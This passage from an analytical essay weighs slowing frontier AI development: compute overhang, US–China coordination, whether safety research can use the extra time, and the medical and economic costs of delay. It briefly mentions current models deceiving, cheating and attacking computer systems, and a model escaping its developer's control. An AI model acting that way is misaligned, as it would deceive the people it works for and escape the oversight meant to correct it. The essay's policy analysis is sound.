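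AI Impacts suggests three reasons why catch-up is rare. Governments seldom lift restrictions completely, investors and skilled workers leave a restricted field, and the supply of an input grows more slowly when one of its main customers stops buying. How much the last reason applies to AI depends on the type of limit. A ban that left chips idle would reduce orders for new ones, but a rule that made companies use their chips to serve customers would keep demand high. The policy that harms users least could therefore also leave the largest overhang.

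*We're not ready* warns about temporary bans on large training runs that don't restrict chip production or the development of better methods. Such a ban might end because people found a way around it, accepted inadequate safeguards, or decided that its supporters had raised a false alarm. Progress could then be much faster, and the international race more intense, than if there had never been a ban.

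A government could reduce this danger by raising the limit gradually. If, after the two-year freeze, the largest permitted training run grew sixfold each year while the chip stock grew 3.3-fold, companies would take four years to absorb the backlog. *Cruxes for overhang* points out that unused chips do not matter while a limit holds. The size of the jump therefore depends mainly on whether the limit ends suddenly.

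### Slowing alone or by agreement

A country that slows down alone can gain no more time than its lead. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, calls this "burning a lead". Suppose American companies are nine months ahead and halve their pace, while Chinese companies continue at full speed. The Chinese companies catch up after 18 months. In that time the Americans make progress that would normally take nine months, so they gain nine months for safety work but lose their lead.

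Fortune (2026) describes a long-held belief that a pause would give China an advantage. Anthropic argues that the political systems in which the most advanced AI is built will shape the rules for its use, and that a good outcome is less likely if authoritarian countries lead. Amodei gives this as one reason a pause would be "both infeasible and undesirable". He would keep export controls on chips alongside the pacing plan described earlier. He also believes that the right choices can make the risks very small, but Zvi objects that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it.

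Lifland, writing for the AI Futures Project, takes Amodei to imply that a domestic slowdown would probably be enough, though Amodei does not say so outright. The AI Futures Project thinks making the risks very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so an international agreement is probably necessary. It proposes that the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then try hard to negotiate. If China insisted on racing, American companies would resume development as slowly as they could without losing, while the government tried to slow China down.

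The extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September would be hard to gain through domestic pacing alone, because it is longer than the lags of three to ten months reported earlier. Rivals would have to slow down too, or the lead would have to grow.

Tighter chip controls may widen the American lead, and followers may have less to copy if American companies slow down. *America First* therefore argues that coordination among American companies might be enough, though its author calls this speculation. The evidence on distillation gives the argument some support.

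Milder safety rules would have a much smaller effect on America's race with China. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the concrete safety measures under discussion would affect the race by perhaps 1 to 2 per cent, while America has a tenfold advantage in computing. It adds that most people who want to pause AI entirely want other countries to pause as well.

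*Plan A* is the most detailed proposal for doing this. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents it as a scenario that the group recommends but does not predict. In it, the American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the scenario, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that development should take "many, many years, maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year. The two countries would move almost all AI chips into data centres that each could inspect. The AI Futures Project estimates that they could trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*.

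The remaining chips become more useful as methods improve. Carlsmith calculates that if the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, a secret project with a tenth of a paused leader's computing could catch up in just over two years. With one per cent, it would take about four and a half years. A project with 1.5 per cent would need about four years at that rate, but only 17 months at the 20-fold yearly rate MIRI estimated for catching up. Methods might improve more slowly during a pause, because a secret project would have few chips for experiments. Carlsmith thinks a large coalition could rely on limits on computing for at least a few years, but doubts that they would last for decades.

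Carlsmith gives an example in which a country's best choice depends on whether it expects its rival to race. Suppose the country expects a 50 per cent chance of human extinction if it builds superintelligence first, 60 per cent if its rival does, and 10 per cent if both hold back. If the rival races, the country has reason to race too. If the rival holds back, racing would add 40 percentage points of extinction risk, which may well outweigh the value of winning. A credible promise to hold back can therefore change the other country's choice. This differs from a prisoner's dilemma, to which people often compare the race, because in a prisoner's dilemma each side does better by racing whatever the other does.

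The example works only if both governments take the danger seriously, and their first reactions to Amodei's September essay were hostile. According to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, US President Donald Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and Chinese leader Xi Jinping called the proposal a "Cold War playbook". The two countries do have some contact, however. The Center for American Progress urged them to discuss pacing at talks in September, in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), and in his November essay Amodei welcomed White House steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

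An agreement would also have to let development resume. A national regulator can approve a company's next model without building models itself, but Carlsmith sees no obvious neutral party to do this between rival countries. American companies would have to show their methods to inspectors who might pass them to China, where a secret project could use them. The countries could avoid this problem by sharing everything or by merging their work into one project, but a single project would concentrate a great deal of power, which Carlsmith considers one of the main ways a slowdown could do more harm than good.

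Amodei and the AI Futures Project agree that China must not simply overtake the United States. They disagree mainly about whether safety work needs one or two more years or many more, and nobody has yet measured how much time it needs.

### Whether safety research can use the time

Amodei thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense, because the models of the time could not act coherently enough to show the dangers that matter. Studying them for this would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Today's models can deceive, cheat and attack computer systems, so researchers can use them to learn how this behaviour arises and how to prevent it. *Cruxes for overhang* likewise argues that time is more valuable when AI is close to having dangerous capabilities, since researchers then have stronger models to study and a clearer idea of the problem.

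A pause can therefore come too early. Researchers might solve most of the problems they can study on existing models and then have to wait for newer models. But they don't need those models to be on public sale, and could study them during the waiting periods that Amodei proposes.

A slowdown could also move people and chips into safety work. Much of this work takes the same skills as capability research, so staff can switch, as more than 100 are doing at Anthropic. The possible gain in computing is larger. Anthropic reportedly uses 6 per cent of its research computing for safety, which is 3 per cent of its total computing if research takes half. The 25 per cent minimum suggested by the AI Futures Project would give safety researchers about as much computing in one year as they would get in eight years at the old share, even if the company bought no more chips.

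Because safety and capability research share skills and methods, strict limits on capability research could hold back safety research, while generous exemptions for safety would let some capability research continue. For example, a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful, including for capability research. Grace lists the related objection that people who avoid capability work lose a good way to learn what safety work requires.

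Automating safety research makes the choice harder. Carlsmith thinks that human safety researchers are too few and too slow, and that AI systems will have to do much of the work. A slowdown would have to leave enough inference compute for that work and allow the use of capable models. Those models may not be good enough yet. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) reports that expert reviewers clearly rejected research papers written by frontier AI agents. It describes a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks that are easy to check and on open-ended ones. If safety research is mostly open-ended, AI may speed up capability research before it speeds up safety research, and a slowdown would give safety research time to catch up.

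Carlsmith discusses Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that the time should first go to making humans smarter, because people at present levels of intelligence cannot make superintelligence safe. Carlsmith expects making humans smarter to take more than a decade if it relies on changing their brains. Copying a brain into a computer might eventually be faster, but fewer than 500 people work directly on it. A pause of two or three years would be wasted on either project unless it could be extended.

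Carlsmith also warns against refusing to resume until there is a formal proof of safety or near-universal agreement. That standard could prolong a pause well after useful research had nearly stopped. Carlsmith prefers to repeat the decision at each new level of capability, much as a capability limit would require. Restraint improves safety only while the risk keeps falling, so the value of extending it depends on how much each further year of work reduces the risk.

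### Delayed medicine and growth

About 60 million of the world's eight billion people, or 0.75 per cent, die each year. Carlsmith puts the yearly risk of a civilisation-ending catastrophe not caused by AI, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, at roughly 0.1 per cent. If safe superintelligence would eliminate both risks, Carlsmith estimates that another year of delay is worthwhile as long as it lowers the risk from AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point.

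Whether to wait depends on whose interests count. Suppose a year of safety work lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe from 20 to 19.5 per cent. Someone who considers only people now alive would not wait, because 0.75 per cent of them would die during the year. Someone concerned mainly with humanity's survival would wait, because half a percentage point is five times the yearly risk from other catastrophes.

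Carlsmith summarises a similar calculation that the philosopher Nick Bostrom made in 2026 for people now alive. Bostrom concluded that a delay of at most a few years would usually benefit them, even if the initial risk from AI were 99 per cent, because the benefit depends on how fast the risk falls. He assumed a yearly death risk of 2.5 per cent, which Carlsmith thinks is too high. Carlsmith also gives great weight to future generations and favours a delay of several years, perhaps considerably more. Existing AI could change the result in either direction, by making biological attacks easier or by helping to defend against them.

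The possible losses from delay are large. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years and greatly speed up economic growth. His own father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If advanced AI could prevent one death in ten, each year of delay would mean about six million more deaths. If it raised economic growth from 2 to 10 per cent a year, a one-year delay would leave output in every later year about 7 per cent lower than without the delay.

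These calculations assume that all the benefits come with the most advanced models. Supporters of a slowdown reply that existing systems still have a great deal to offer. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* finds that even if AI progress slowed significantly, new ways of building AI into products and services could still make it more capable. In the *Plan A* scenario, AI still changes the economy so much during the slowdown that only 8 per cent of Americans do paid work by the mid-2030s. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote the scenario, say that one purpose of the extra time is to share AI's benefits more widely. The scenario illustrates how this might work but is not evidence that it would.

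Kapoor and colleagues offer a more general reason to think that we would lose less by delaying AI than it seems. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think people and organisations will change more slowly, and that this will limit how fast AI has its effects. New drugs, for example, have to go through clinical trials that take years. If a drug takes two years to discover and seven to test, an AI that halved the discovery time would get it to patients one year sooner, while halving the testing time would save three and a half years.

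History offers some support for the idea that a delay could last. According to Grace, Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939. In 1930 alone, about 300,000 Americans died of bacterial illnesses. Grace also reports that the US drug regulator banned human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. The ban is evidence that societies can hold back a valuable technology for decades, and that doing so can do great harm.

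Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing AI can give people valuable time to shape the technology's effects, but they object when protecting existing arrangements becomes a goal in itself, as in resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. They would rather speed up drug testing and make society better able to withstand AI's harms. An earlier essay on the same website, *AI as Normal Technology*, argues that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turned out to develop like earlier technologies.

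If organisations set the pace of adoption, slowing frontier research also does less to protect people from harms that spread through ordinary use, such as job losses, because companies would keep adopting existing models. It could still delay harms that do not depend on wide adoption, such as an attack by a model that escapes its developer's control. The losses to medicine and economic growth would depend on how much of the benefit requires more capable models and how much could come from using existing ones more fully.
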